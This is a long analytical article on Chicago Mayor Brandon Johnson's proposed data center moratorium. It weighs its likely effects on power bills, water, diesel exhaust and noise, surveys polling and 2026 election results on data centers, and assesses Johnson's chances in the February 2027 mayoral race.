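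A pause could affect the cost of local wires more directly. A large data center may need new cables and substations, and other customers can pay part of the cost through ComEd's delivery charges. ComEd's special tariff for large projects would make Gabal cover some of that cost, but it wouldn't apply to a smaller project. Delaying such projects would give regulators time to decide who should pay, but any savings would depend on what they decide.

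Oscar Sanchez, who runs the Southeast Environmental Task Force, worries about power outages as well as bills. He told Inside Climate News that data centers would make outages worse during storms. Most storm outages happen because wind or lightning damages local lines, which data centers don't cause. But data centers can contribute to a regional power shortage. PJM says its reserve shortfall doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to supply everyone, but it would be running the grid with smaller reserves and more risk. A pause in one city would do little for those reserves or for the price.

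### The POWER Act would change who pays

The state could do more about bills than the city. The Protecting Our Water, Energy, and Ratepayers (POWER) Act would make Illinois data centers pay more of the costs they now share with everyone else. Johnson urged legislators to pass it when he signed his executive order, but Sheridan notes that it targets hyperscale data centers, which Chicago doesn't have.

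The bill would require utilities to write rules that keep existing customers from subsidizing the local wires and long-distance transmission lines that data centers need. Data centers would also pay any PJM costs they cause in Illinois. A data center that wants guaranteed service, even when demand is high, would have to bring new clean power, according to the Citizens Utility Board, which supports the bill. The law firm DLA Piper describes this last provision more strictly, saying data centers would have to fund their own renewable generation. It says they would also have to disclose their water use, contribute to an environmental justice fund and reach benefits agreements with local groups.

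New power plants would help more than anything else in the bill, because they would add supply to a market that is short of it. Charging data centers for their share of PJM's costs would help Illinois households even if the auction price stayed high. But Illinois can't charge data centers in Virginia or Ohio, which buy capacity from the same market and push up the price ComEd's customers pay. The POWER Act would shield Chicagoans from part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

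The POWER Act stalled in the spring session (Thorsberg, 2026, *Illinois Fails to Pass Landmark Act*) and again in the fall. State Senator Ram Villivalam of Chicago, who sponsors the act, is also sponsoring an alternative that environmental advocates call a "skinny" data center bill, according to Doughterty. If the POWER Act doesn't pass in January's short session, supporters will have to start over with a new legislature.

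Regulators may act before legislators do. The Illinois Commerce Commission's investigation into the costs of large users is due to finish by early 2027. Bowring wants PJM, the regional grid operator, to take data centers out of its main auction and have them contract for their own power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. Households would no longer pay for optimistic demand forecasts, and the companies that made them would carry the risk. This would do far more for a ComEd customer than any measure before the City Council, but neither Johnson nor the council can adopt it.

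### Water

The usual estimates of water use are 300,000 gallons a day for a typical data center and 5 million for a hyperscale one. These probably don't apply to Chicago's data centers. WTTW News attributed both figures to records it didn't name.

CBS News' *Data centers for AI use huge amounts of electricity, water* attributes the larger figure to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit in Washington. The institute found that large data centers can consume "up to" 5 million gallons a day, so the figure is a maximum for very big facilities, not an average. The smaller figure probably also comes from the institute, which has said that a medium-sized data center can use up to about 110 million gallons a year, or about 300,000 a day.

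The national total gives more reason to doubt the estimate. The Water Foundation puts the direct water consumption of all US data centers at 17 billion to 19 billion gallons a year. If each of Chicago's 39 data centers used 300,000 gallons a day, together they would use about 4.3 billion gallons a year, nearly a quarter of the national total. That isn't believable for a few dozen buildings, some of which draw only a few megawatts. The comparison is imperfect because the national figure covers only water consumed, mostly through evaporation, and a building can take in more than it consumes. But the gap between intake and consumption would have to be enormous for the estimate to be right.

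Even if the 300,000 figure were right, Chicago could supply the water. The city's two treatment plants pump very roughly 750 million gallons a day from Lake Michigan for Chicago and more than 100 suburbs. At that rate, all 39 data centers would use about 12 million gallons a day, or 1.6% of that. One hyperscale data center at the 5 million gallon ceiling would use 0.7%. That is a lot for a single customer and might require bigger pipes, but it wouldn't threaten the city's supply.

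A data center's water use depends mostly on its cooling system. Evaporative systems, which are especially common in newer and larger facilities, consume much more water than systems that recirculate water or cool with air. Research by the Alliance for the Great Lakes, cited by ABC7 Chicago's *Our Chicago*, found that some data centers use little water while others use up to 5 million gallons a day. The reports that data centers must now file under Maria Hadden's benchmarking ordinance should show where Chicago's buildings fall in that range.

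Two-thirds of the data centers built since 2022 are in places already short of water, according to the Water Foundation. Chicago isn't short of water, although a US Supreme Court decree limits how much Illinois may take from Lake Michigan. Johnson is right that access to the Great Lakes is worth protecting, but water is one of the weaker reasons to halt the kind of data center developers want to build downtown.

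Data centers use more water indirectly, through the power plants that supply their electricity, than they use on site. The Water Foundation cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons of indirect use for 2023, more than ten times direct consumption. Little of that would come from Chicago's water system, and a city pause would barely reduce it.

### Diesel exhaust and noise

Exhaust and noise from data centers matter more in Chicago than they would in a place with more open land. Jared Patton, who manages projects at the city's Department of Environment, explained why in WTTW's *What Sustainable Data Center Development Could Look Like in Chicago* (2026). A suburban developer can muffle the sound by surrounding a data center with a wide belt of trees and other plants, but in the Loop there may be another building across an alley.

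Cooling equipment is the more constant nuisance because it runs day and night. Switching to a system that uses less water can make the noise worse, since air cooling needs large fans. It also generally uses more electricity. The city would therefore be unwise to regulate water without considering noise, because a strict limit on water use could save water that Chicago has in abundance but expose neighbors to more fan noise.

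Backup generators also make noise, but the bigger worry is their exhaust, which can aggravate asthma. Jen Walling of the Illinois Environmental Council told ABC7 that residents near data centers in Aurora have complained of smelling the generators. The plan for 300 W. Adams would put ten generators on the roof of a 12-story building, with taller buildings nearby.

The exhaust is intermittent, though. Federal rules generally limit emergency generators to 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance, about 1% of the time, but don't limit how long they can run in an emergency. They probably add little to the city's air pollution over a year. A resident downwind of several generators during a test, or throughout a long blackout, could still breathe a lot of exhaust, and an annual average wouldn't show it.

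One popular way to lower electricity bills could make this pollution worse. PJM is working on a "connect and manage" system, under which data centers that don't bring their own power supply would have to draw less from the grid when it is strained. A data center could comply by switching to its diesel generators, which would tend to happen on the hottest afternoons, when smog is often at its worst. The Citizens Utility Board wants these data centers to reduce their operations or use batteries instead. Chicago could require the same through its air permits, and it would be sensible to do so before PJM's system takes effect.

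There is little evidence about Chicago itself. Patton named generators and cooling as the main local problems, but he gave no measurements of air quality or noise near the city's 39 data centers. Diesel engines clearly pollute and big fans are loud, but measurements would help the city decide how far data centers should be from homes and whether better equipment would solve the problem without a ban.

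### What the city's working group found

The Sustainable Data Centers Working Group met every month from January 2025 through June 2026, according to the city's account, which Sawyer (2026) copied in the post *July 2026*. It heard from utilities, industry experts, environmental organizations and community groups, and looked at how other places regulate data centers. In July it sent its report to the council's technology and environment committees.

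Accounts differ on who belonged to the group. Sheridan describes a panel that included environmental activists, industry leaders and department heads. In a September 2025 presentation, Patton listed five city departments as members (Environment, Law, Planning and Development, Public Health, and Technology and Innovation) and said outside experts would join "as appropriate." The outsiders were probably advisers more than full members, so the group was less of a negotiation between industry and activists than Sheridan's description might suggest.

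It reviewed evidence and policies, but had no benchmarking reports because the city still exempted data centers. It found that data centers create noise and air pollution nearby and that, more broadly, their heavy electricity use makes power less affordable and adds to climate change. Patton had already told suburban officials in 2025 that the effects on the energy sector were significant and went beyond the city. He also said that some data centers were "doing great things," a point that rarely comes up in the campaign for a moratorium.

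The group recommended comprehensive rules for future data centers, according to Greenberg Traurig. It wanted them to report their energy and water use, which the council has since required, and to undergo more review before they open. Patton warned against copying another city's rules because Chicago's data centers sit much closer to their neighbors than most.

At a council hearing in July, the group's leaders warned that data centers could raise electricity costs and jeopardize the city's climate goals. Sarah Moskowitz, who runs the Citizens Utility Board, said policymakers "at multiple levels" would have to act to keep bills from rising further. The city has started to work at other levels. Its 2025 presentation mentioned a coalition of cities in PJM's region and proposed state legislation, and in June 2026 Chicago joined 40 other cities around the world in a pact on cleaner and cheaper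 data centers.

These findings support the stricter rules in Johnson's executive order. They also support Bill Conway's plan to review every new data center at least as strongly as they support a moratorium. A city can regulate the local problems because they come from particular equipment in particular places, but the electricity problems are mostly too big for a city to solve.

### Which harms a city pause could prevent

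A pause would most help people who live or work next to a building that a developer wants to convert. It would keep new generators and cooling equipment away from them for a year, and it could protect them permanently if the city used that time to write rules on distance, noise and engine emissions. People beside the 39 existing data centers would benefit only where the pause stopped an expansion. They need the new air and noise rules, which Johnson can put in place without the council.

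A pause's effect on water depends on where developers go instead. It would protect neighborhoods with old or small pipes from a large new customer, but it might do nothing for Lake Michigan. Elk Grove Village, the most likely alternative for many developers, buys lake water that Chicago treats and pumps, so a data center that moved there could draw on the same treatment plants as one in the Loop.

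Carbon emissions from power plants would also be about the same whether the servers were inside or outside the city limits. Synapse estimated that new data centers in ComEd's territory would add 84 million short tons of carbon dioxide by 2040.

The moratorium would do the least to lower electricity bills, the harm that affects the most Chicagoans. A renter on the Far North Side who lives far from any data center pays the higher capacity price, and would keep paying it if the council passed the moratorium tomorrow.

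## How strongly voters oppose data centers

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 27% were in favor. Opposition was higher in the Midwest, at 76%. The survey ran from March 2 to 18, 2026. Gallup has asked a similar question about nuclear power plants since 2001, and opposition to those has never passed 63%.

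Two months later, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs and tech startups, got a very different result. In its survey, 38% of registered voters favored a data center near their home and 34% opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). But 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. Milltown surveyed 6,872 voters from May 10 to 20, according to Particle.news' *Half of Voters Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data‑Center Construction*.

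### Why Gallup and Milltown disagree

The answer choices explain part of the gap. Gallup offered four, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" (Jones 2026), so people without a firm view had to lean one way or decline to answer. In Milltown's poll, 27% fell somewhere between support and opposition. But even if all of them had opposed a data center, Milltown would have found 61% against, still ten points below Gallup's figure.

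In June, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 3,200 adults almost the same question as Gallup but added "no opinion" as a choice. About 65% still opposed a local data center, and fewer than one in five favored it (*Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026). Offering a neutral choice seems to lower opposition by only a few points.

The mention of AI probably matters more. Gallup asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence," and Virginia's question also mentioned AI. Axios describes Milltown's question only as being about a data center near home. If Milltown left AI out, it avoided a word that many people dislike. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants.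 They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but treat a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry. Earlier questions in each survey may also have influenced people's answers.

Timing can't explain the gap, because opposition was rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed in a survey that ended in March and 61% in one that ended in July. Heatmap Pro's polling showed a steeper rise, from just over four in ten last fall (Heatmap) to three-quarters in August (NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026)).

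Like Milltown, the consulting group Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that tech companies help fund, found less opposition than Gallup. Data centers were the least popular of the ten kinds of development they asked about, but 46% of respondents opposed them, compared with 71% in Gallup's poll, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts researchers discuss their own result, which was much closer to Gallup's.

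| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose one nearby | Support one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% |
| University of Virginia | June | 3,200 adults | 65% | under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | not reported |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | about 75% | not reported |
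| University of Massachusetts | August | 1,000 adults | 65% | about 11% |
| Public First and the foundation | published in September | US adults | 46% | 26% |

Milltown is the only one of the seven with more supporters than opponents. But its moratorium result bears more directly on Johnson's proposal than any question about living near a data center. At least 15% of its voters favored a moratorium without opposing a data center near their own home. A moratorium can attract undecided voters because it is a smaller commitment than a permanent ban.

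In Oregon, 66% of voters and 77% of Democrats supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, according to VanderHart (2026), in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*. The Portland firm DHM Research surveyed 600 registered voters from July 23 to 28 and paid for the poll itself.

### What people object to

Polls differ on why people oppose data centers. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned economic harm, which included higher utility bills. But *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai in which higher electricity bills came first, at 23%.

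Harvard's Salata Institute used statistics to try to separate people's reasons for opposing data centers. On their own, beliefs about electricity prices seemed to predict opposition well. That relationship weakened by about half once researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. A city moratorium fits this finding because it could do more about noise than about electricity bills.

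Only 8% of respondents in Milltown's poll lived near a data center, Fortune (2026) reported, which means few opponents are speaking from experience. Some may also be willing to change their minds for money. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a minority are firmly opposed and a much larger group less so.

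### Opinion in Illinois and Chicago

The best Illinois poll comes from the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, which has a stake in the results because it is pushing the POWER Act. The coalition hired Global Strategy Group to survey 800 likely voters from March 16 to 19. In *Poll*, Miller (2026) reported that 68% supported legislation to limit data centers' effects on bills, climate and water "while still allowing them to be built." Of the 21% who opposed it, more than half said they didn't want data centers built at all.

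Miller adds the two groups together and gets 80% who want either "guardrails" or no construction. Adding them is fair, but the question's wording helped raise the total by describing the benefits of regulation and none of the costs, such as lost construction work. The question also didn't offer a temporary halt, so the 68% who chose regulation can't be counted as supporters of Johnson's moratorium. If anything, their preference for rules that still allow building seems closer to Bill Conway's ordinance.

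On a less loaded question in the same poll, 51% of respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 30% favorably. The poll was taken in March, before much of the national rise in opposition.

None of these polls covers Chicago alone, but they give some idea of opinion there. Gallup found no meaningful difference between cities and other places, and Democrats, who dominate Chicago, object more than Republicans. Opposition also grows as data centers get closer to home. Lundry reports that in a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. For most Chicagoans, a citywide moratorium is somewhere between a statewide and a local question, since the nearest proposed data center may be ten miles away. A clear majority of Chicago voters probably support Johnson's position, though perhaps not the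 three-quarters that the national polls suggest.

### Holding a view and voting on it

A voter who opposes data centers may still vote for a candidate who welcomes them if crime, schools or taxes matter more to that voter. Political scientists call an issue's weight in a voter's choice its salience. When an issue has low salience, a candidate gains little by siding with the majority, even a huge one.

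Few voters call data centers the most important issue, which is the strictest measure of salience. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters called them the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters about the most important issue in their vote, and data centers ranked 14th of 15, also with 3%. OpenAI paid for TrueDot's survey and would presumably like politicians to think the issue is minor, but NBC's figure is the same. The economy came first for voters of both parties, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026).

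Other measures make the issue look much bigger. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But 90% said the same of government corruption, and 89% of the cost of living, so most voters evidently rated more than one issue that highly.

TrueDot ran an experiment that shows how much the way a question is asked affects the answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. Even 33% probably overestimates the share of votes the issue changed, since someone who always votes for Democrats can sincerely say that a Democrat's stand on data centers influenced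 their choice.

When party loyalty conflicts with opposition to data centers, voters usually stay with their party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a data center in their community but still voted mostly for Republicans. Lundry puts opposition at 62% among Republicans and 87% among Democrats.

Pennsylvania is a similar case. The Philadelphia Inquirer, the New York Times and Siena University polled 760 likely voters there from August 17 to 21. Six in ten opposed building AI data centers in the United States, as did 83% of those under 30, according to the Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). The poll didn't measure how many would switch candidates over the issue. Some people who had backed Josh Shapiro, the state's popular governor, in 2022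 told reporters that his early support for the industry had made them consider staying home, but a handful of interviews can't show how common that was.

In a July Quinnipiac University poll, which the Inquirer also cites, 56% of voters approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24% approved of his handling of data centers. So at least 32% of voters, more than half of his supporters, approved of him without approving of his handling of the issue.

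The University of Virginia's monitor makes a stronger claim, that politicians' stands on data centers "could determine their next election." It had gathered more than 7,300 responses by October, but its four briefs cover what people think and what might change their minds, not how they vote. The Illinois poll came closer by asking how respondents would view their state legislator for supporting the coalition's bill. It found that 37% would think better of the legislator and 17% would think worse, while 48% said it would make no difference.

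### Elections before the midterms

In November 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard won seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electric utilities, each with more than 60% of the vote. They campaigned against rising power bills and blamed data centers for part of the increase. But the Republican incumbents had approved a series of rate increases, so voters had a good reason to remove them apart from data centers.

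In northern Virginia, Democrat John McAuliff narrowly unseated Geary Higgins, a Republican state delegate. This race is a better example because the district borders the world's largest cluster of data centers and McAuliff made them a central issue. But Democrats gained 13 seats in the House of Delegates in that election, most of them without campaigning heavily on data centers.

The Illinois primaries in March 2026 are less encouraging for Johnson, who took up the issue after progressives, including some he supported, had campaigned on it. Most progressives in the state's congressional primaries lost, according to Roll Call (2026). They included Junaid Ahmed, a tech entrepreneur who ran in the 8th District with the backing of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who have both pushed for a national pause on data centers. Kat Abughazaleh lost in the 9th District,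 but Daniel Biss also ran there as a progressive, so her defeat wasn't a rejection of progressive ideas.

AI and cryptocurrency groups also did poorly, spending nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries and mostly losing (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). None of these results can confidently be attributed to data centers. The primaries also came before most of the summer's rise in opposition, so a campaign against data centers might do better now.

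The industry's critics did better in later primaries. In Oregon, Myrna Munoz beat a sitting Democratic state senator in a race where data centers featured heavily, VanderHart reported. Abdul El-Sayed narrowly won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August after calling for a stop to new approvals until federal rules were in place. Data centers fit his campaign's attacks on money in politics but weren't its centerpiece, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). These primaries resemble Chicago's race more closely than a general election does, because voters couldn't simply choose by party, but two races are limited evidence.

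### The November 2026 midterms

Lundry tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes overall. Other counts differ slightly because they include different measures, and Reason counted 41 measures and two defeats.

Illinois voters were at least as hostile. Five townships held advisory votes on whether to allow data centers, and voters in all five said no. In Morgan County, in western Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters favored restrictions. These margins probably overstate how strongly Chicago voters would oppose data centers. Most of these places are rural and face very large projects, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized.

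Seven moratoriums, all in Maine, averaged 74% support, while five measures that only set up a process, such as a public vote on large developments, averaged 51%. As a campaign promise, Johnson's simple pause may therefore be more popular with voters than Conway's review.

In a ballot measure, though, it doesn't matter how much voters care about the issue relative to others, because they are voting on it alone. Someone who cares only slightly about data centers can vote against them without compromising on other issues, whereas choosing a candidate means accepting a whole set of positions.

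Candidates who attacked data centers also won some big races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." In South Carolina, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Annie Andrews defeated Senator Graham, who had taken $4.5 million in AI money and whom Andrews's ads called "Data Center Darline."

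In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after urging him to impose a data center moratorium until the legislature could act. James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers feared for their water (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026).

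But Democrats were winning almost everywhere. By November 6 they had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). President Trump was unpopular, prices were high, and 74% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor. Many winning candidates would therefore have shared any position that most Democrats held.

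Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters." Republicans in general lean toward the industry on data centers, so the figure would suggest that being a booster hurt candidates only if boosters lost more often than skeptical Republicans in similar districts. Newsweek doesn't make that comparison. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the group that released the poll, has an interest in the finding, and the 21-point advantage doesn't measure how many votes the issue changed.

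### Whether opposing data centers wins votes

In the most direct test so far, however, Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis of ad data that Reason cites. Campaign operatives from both parties had also told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

That comparison isn't decisive, because candidates in hard races may use an attack that candidates in safe ones don't need. Reason magazine offers another explanation, that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. The winning governors' positions fit this explanation well. ABC News, citing the project Data Center Watch, reported that 32 of 34 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

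In two governors' races, both candidates moved toward restricting data centers. In Wisconsin, David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. In Pennsylvania, Shapiro announced tighter rules in August, but his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, went further and called for a temporary pause on all data center development. Garrity's position was the closest to Johnson's, but she lost to a popular incumbent in a Democratic year.

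There is good evidence that openly supporting data centers has become politically risky, and very good evidence that voters will reject them when that is the only question. The evidence that opposing them wins elections is much weaker. The issue could plausibly have shifted the vote by a point or two in some close races, especially where an opponent had a record of helping the industry, but nobody has separated that effect from the Democratic landslide. A candidate would be most likely to gain from opposing data centers if rivals defended them, and would gain little if every rival also promised to restrain them.

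## Whether the issue can help Johnson win in February 2027

Johnson's approval rating among Chicagoans was 25% in December 2025, 23% in July 2026 and 22% in October, according to polls commissioned by the University of Chicago's Mansueto Institute for Urban Innovation. In the July poll, only 13.6% of likely voters wanted him to run again, Miller reported.

Johnson's approval has been consistently low, with little clear decline. The research organization NORC interviewed 1,194 adults for the July poll, which had a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain a three-point drop over ten months. NORC finished those interviews in June, well before Johnson signed his executive order on data centers. If the issue had greatly changed his standing, the October figure would probably have reflected it. But polls of this size can't reliably detect a gain of a point or two, and some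 people may have answered the fall poll before he introduced the moratorium.

Other evidence is slightly better for Johnson. Miller said an April Suffolk University poll for the Chicago Tribune showed him "clawing his way out of his deep hole" on favorability, and that President Trump was no doubt helping. Favorability measures whether people like a politician, so it can rise while they still think he is doing a bad job. The share of people who weren't excited about Johnson also fell from 58% in July to 55% in October, though that change is within the margin of error too.

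William Galston of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg Government in January that Johnson was "in real trouble" over his re-election. Analysts were more cautious after the October poll, according to CBS News' *Despite Brandon Johnson's low approval ratings, analysts say it's too early*. Their caution was reasonable because a third of likely voters hadn't chosen a candidate.

### The October poll

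WTTW News' *Giannoulias, Quigley, Wilson — But Not Johnson — Among First to File Signatures* (2026) reported the latest poll of the whole field, the university's October survey. Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, led with 25% of likely voters. The third column below leaves out the 34% who were unsure.

| Candidate | Share of likely voters | Share of those who named a candidate | Excited about the candidate |
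|---|---|---|---|
| Alexi Giannoulias | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Brandon Johnson | 13.6% | 21% | 32% |
| Susana Mendoza | 9.5% | 14% | 46% |
| Willie Wilson | 6% | 9% | not reported |
| Everyone else | about 12% | 18% | 39% for Maria Pappas |

Johnson's 13.6% equals the share who said in July that they wanted him to run again, but this is probably a coincidence because the questions were different. He leads Mendoza, the state comptroller, by only about four points, so second place is far from settled.

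An early lead in a Chicago mayoral race can also disappear. *Chicago poll shows crime and public safety far above any other issues* (Miller, 2022) reported that Congressman Jesús "Chuy" García led a December 2022 poll conducted for Operating Engineers Local 150, a construction union. García finished fourth two months later, and Johnson became mayor.

Giannoulias has more than $19 million, which WTTW News called a massive lead in campaign funding, while Johnson entered the race short of money. That makes the data center issue more useful to Johnson than it would be to a rich candidate, because proposing a citywide halt gets him on the evening news for free, and he may not be able to afford television advertisements on the subject.

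### The challenge to Johnson's petitions

Fifteen people filed petitions to run against Johnson, according to CBS News' *Chicago mayor election*. Giannoulias, Wilson and Congressman Mike Quigley all filed on October 19, the first day. Johnson didn't, so he lost a chance to be listed first on the ballot.

Johnson may not be on the ballot. Each candidate needs 12,500 valid signatures, and Johnson filed nearly 32,000, but Rickey Hendon, a former state senator working for Wilson, challenged more than 25,000 of them, according to Focal News' *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson Faces Ballot Challenge as Petition Reviews Continue* (2026). The pages Johnson submitted included photocopies and some petitions for City Treasurer Melissa Conyears-Ervin.

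Focal News' *Mayor Johnson's Ballot Fate Hinges on Second Round of Petition Review* reported on December 4 that Johnson was a few thousand signatures above the minimum after election officials checked them one by one. Officials still had to check the people who collected the signatures, including whether each gave a valid address and had the sheets notarized. This second stage could be more dangerous for Johnson because a problem with one collector can invalidate every signature on that person's sheets. He called the challenge "silly" and expects to survive it.

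According to *Chicago mayoral election* (Premus, 2026), the Chicago Board of Elections scheduled a hearing for December 7 on challenges to Johnson and John Kelly, a lobbyist also running for mayor. The board must certify the final ballot by December 17. It has never removed an incumbent mayor from the ballot, and Johnson's cushion of signatures suggests it won't remove him. But he has spent weeks of the campaign answering questions about photocopied signatures when he could have been talking about data centers or other issues of his choice.

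The field may also shrink before December 17. Giannoulias planned to examine everyone's petitions, and Wilson's campaign has also challenged Danielle Carter-Walters, a candidate from the group Chicago Flips Red. It matters to Johnson which candidates are removed, because he benefits when many opponents split the vote against him.

### What his rivals say about data centers

Mendoza is the best-known candidate to criticize the moratorium from the industry's side. Talking Points Memo reports that she considers the backlash against data centers overblown and says a ban on new ones doesn't address the 39 already operating in Chicago.

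Mendoza's second point is a fair criticism of the moratorium. But Johnson's executive order applies to existing data centers, and having 39 buildings already running could equally justify stricter rules. Polls partly support Mendoza if she means that voters don't care much about the subject, but she is wrong if she means that few people object to data centers.

Talking Points Memo also reports that some of Johnson's other opponents in the race say the moratorium doesn't go far enough and accuse him of buying time until the election, but it doesn't name or quote them. They may want a longer halt, a permanent ban or rules that start sooner. Bill Conway, the alderperson who wants regulation without a pause, has made a similar complaint about speed.

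It is unclear where Giannoulias stands on data centers, and Quigley, Wilson and Cook County Treasurer Pappas don't seem to have made them a prominent part of their campaigns. As a front-runner, Giannoulias has little reason to start an argument about them. Opposing the moratorium would put him on the unpopular side, while supporting it would give Johnson credit and might annoy the construction unions, which see data centers as work for their members. He could avoid both problems by promising strict rules and saying little about the moratorium.

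Candidates from both parties in this year's race for governor also hoped to distinguish themselves on data centers, according to WGLT's *Data centers emerging as key issue in Illinois governor’s race* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a mainstream Illinois Democrat, has told communities they can refuse data centers but has not called for a statewide halt. If a rival took the same position, Johnson would find it hard to portray them as a friend of the industry.

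### What it takes to reach the runoff

Johnson reached the 2023 runoff with 21.6% of the vote, behind Paul Vallas with 32.9%. Lori Lightfoot, the mayor at the time, came third with 16.8%, so Johnson needed only a little more than that to advance. In 2019, when 14 candidates ran, Toni Preckwinkle, the president of the Cook County Board, reached the runoff with 16.0%.

If nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates advance to a runoff. The share needed to finish second is lower when the other votes are scattered, and in a field this large, 15% to 20% would probably be enough. If undecided voters in the October poll split the same way as the other respondents, Giannoulias would get about 38%, Johnson 21% and Mendoza 14%. Johnson would advance comfortably, with almost the same share as in 2023.

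But undecided voters may not split that way. Nearly everyone in Chicago already has an opinion of the mayor, so a voter who still hasn't picked him in October may be looking for an alternative. If Johnson won only a tenth of the undecided voters and Mendoza won a quarter, she would finish ahead of him, 18% to 17%.

Johnson's chances would worsen if his weaker opponents dropped out and their supporters united behind one candidate. Mendoza and the candidates below Wilson together had more than 21% in the October poll, compared with Johnson's 13.6%. Christopher Berry, the Mansueto Institute's faculty director, said in a statement quoted by WTTW News that a lot would depend on how the field consolidates.

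The data center issue could win Johnson some votes, but probably not many. About 565,000 people voted in the first round in 2023. In national polls, about 3% of voters call data centers their most important issue, which would be about 17,000 people at that turnout. If Johnson would have won a fifth of them anyway and the moratorium raised his share to half, he would gain about 5,000 votes, or 0.9 percentage points.

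That could decide a closer race for second place, but it wouldn't have changed who finished second in either of the last two elections. Johnson finished about 27,000 votes ahead of Lightfoot in 2023, and Preckwinkle beat the third-place candidate by about 7,000 in 2019.

The estimate is rough, and the 3% comes from voters thinking about national politics. More Chicagoans might care about data centers in a city election, since the mayor has some power over what gets built, or fewer might, since Chicago has no hyperscale data centers. The issue could also change the votes of people who rank it second or third. But the moratorium would have to move several times as many voters as estimated to gain Johnson even the four points that separated him from Mendoza in October.

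### Why he could reach the runoff and still lose it

Johnson could reach the runoff and still lose badly, as Preckwinkle did in 2019. She advanced with 16.0% of the first-round vote, then won only 26% in the runoff and lost all 50 wards to Lightfoot. Her committed supporters were enough to get her into the runoff, but most of the people who had voted for someone else didn't want her as mayor.

Johnson did much better in 2023, climbing from 21.6% in the first round to 52.2% in the runoff. He was new to most voters then, and he benefited from many Democrats' distrust of his opponent, Paul Vallas, who had the police union's endorsement and had once described himself as more of a Republican. Giannoulias has won statewide elections as a Democrat, so Johnson would find it much harder to raise the same doubts about him.

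Giannoulias also has few detractors. In July only 14.5% of likely voters said they weren't excited about him, compared with 16% for Mendoza and 20% for Quigley, Miller reported. Some of those figures are low because voters knew little about the candidates. Johnson would have about six weeks between the two rounds to make Giannoulias less popular, but Giannoulias would have far more money to respond.

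The October poll suggests that Johnson would need votes from people who aren't excited about a second term. In that poll, 32% were excited about him, 55% were not, and the other 13% were somewhere in between. If the runoff electorate resembled the people polled, winning everyone in the first group and half of the last would give him less than 39%, so he would also need about a fifth of those who weren't excited. That is possible, since people often vote for a candidate who doesn't excite them, but few of these voters would choose Johnson because of data centers.

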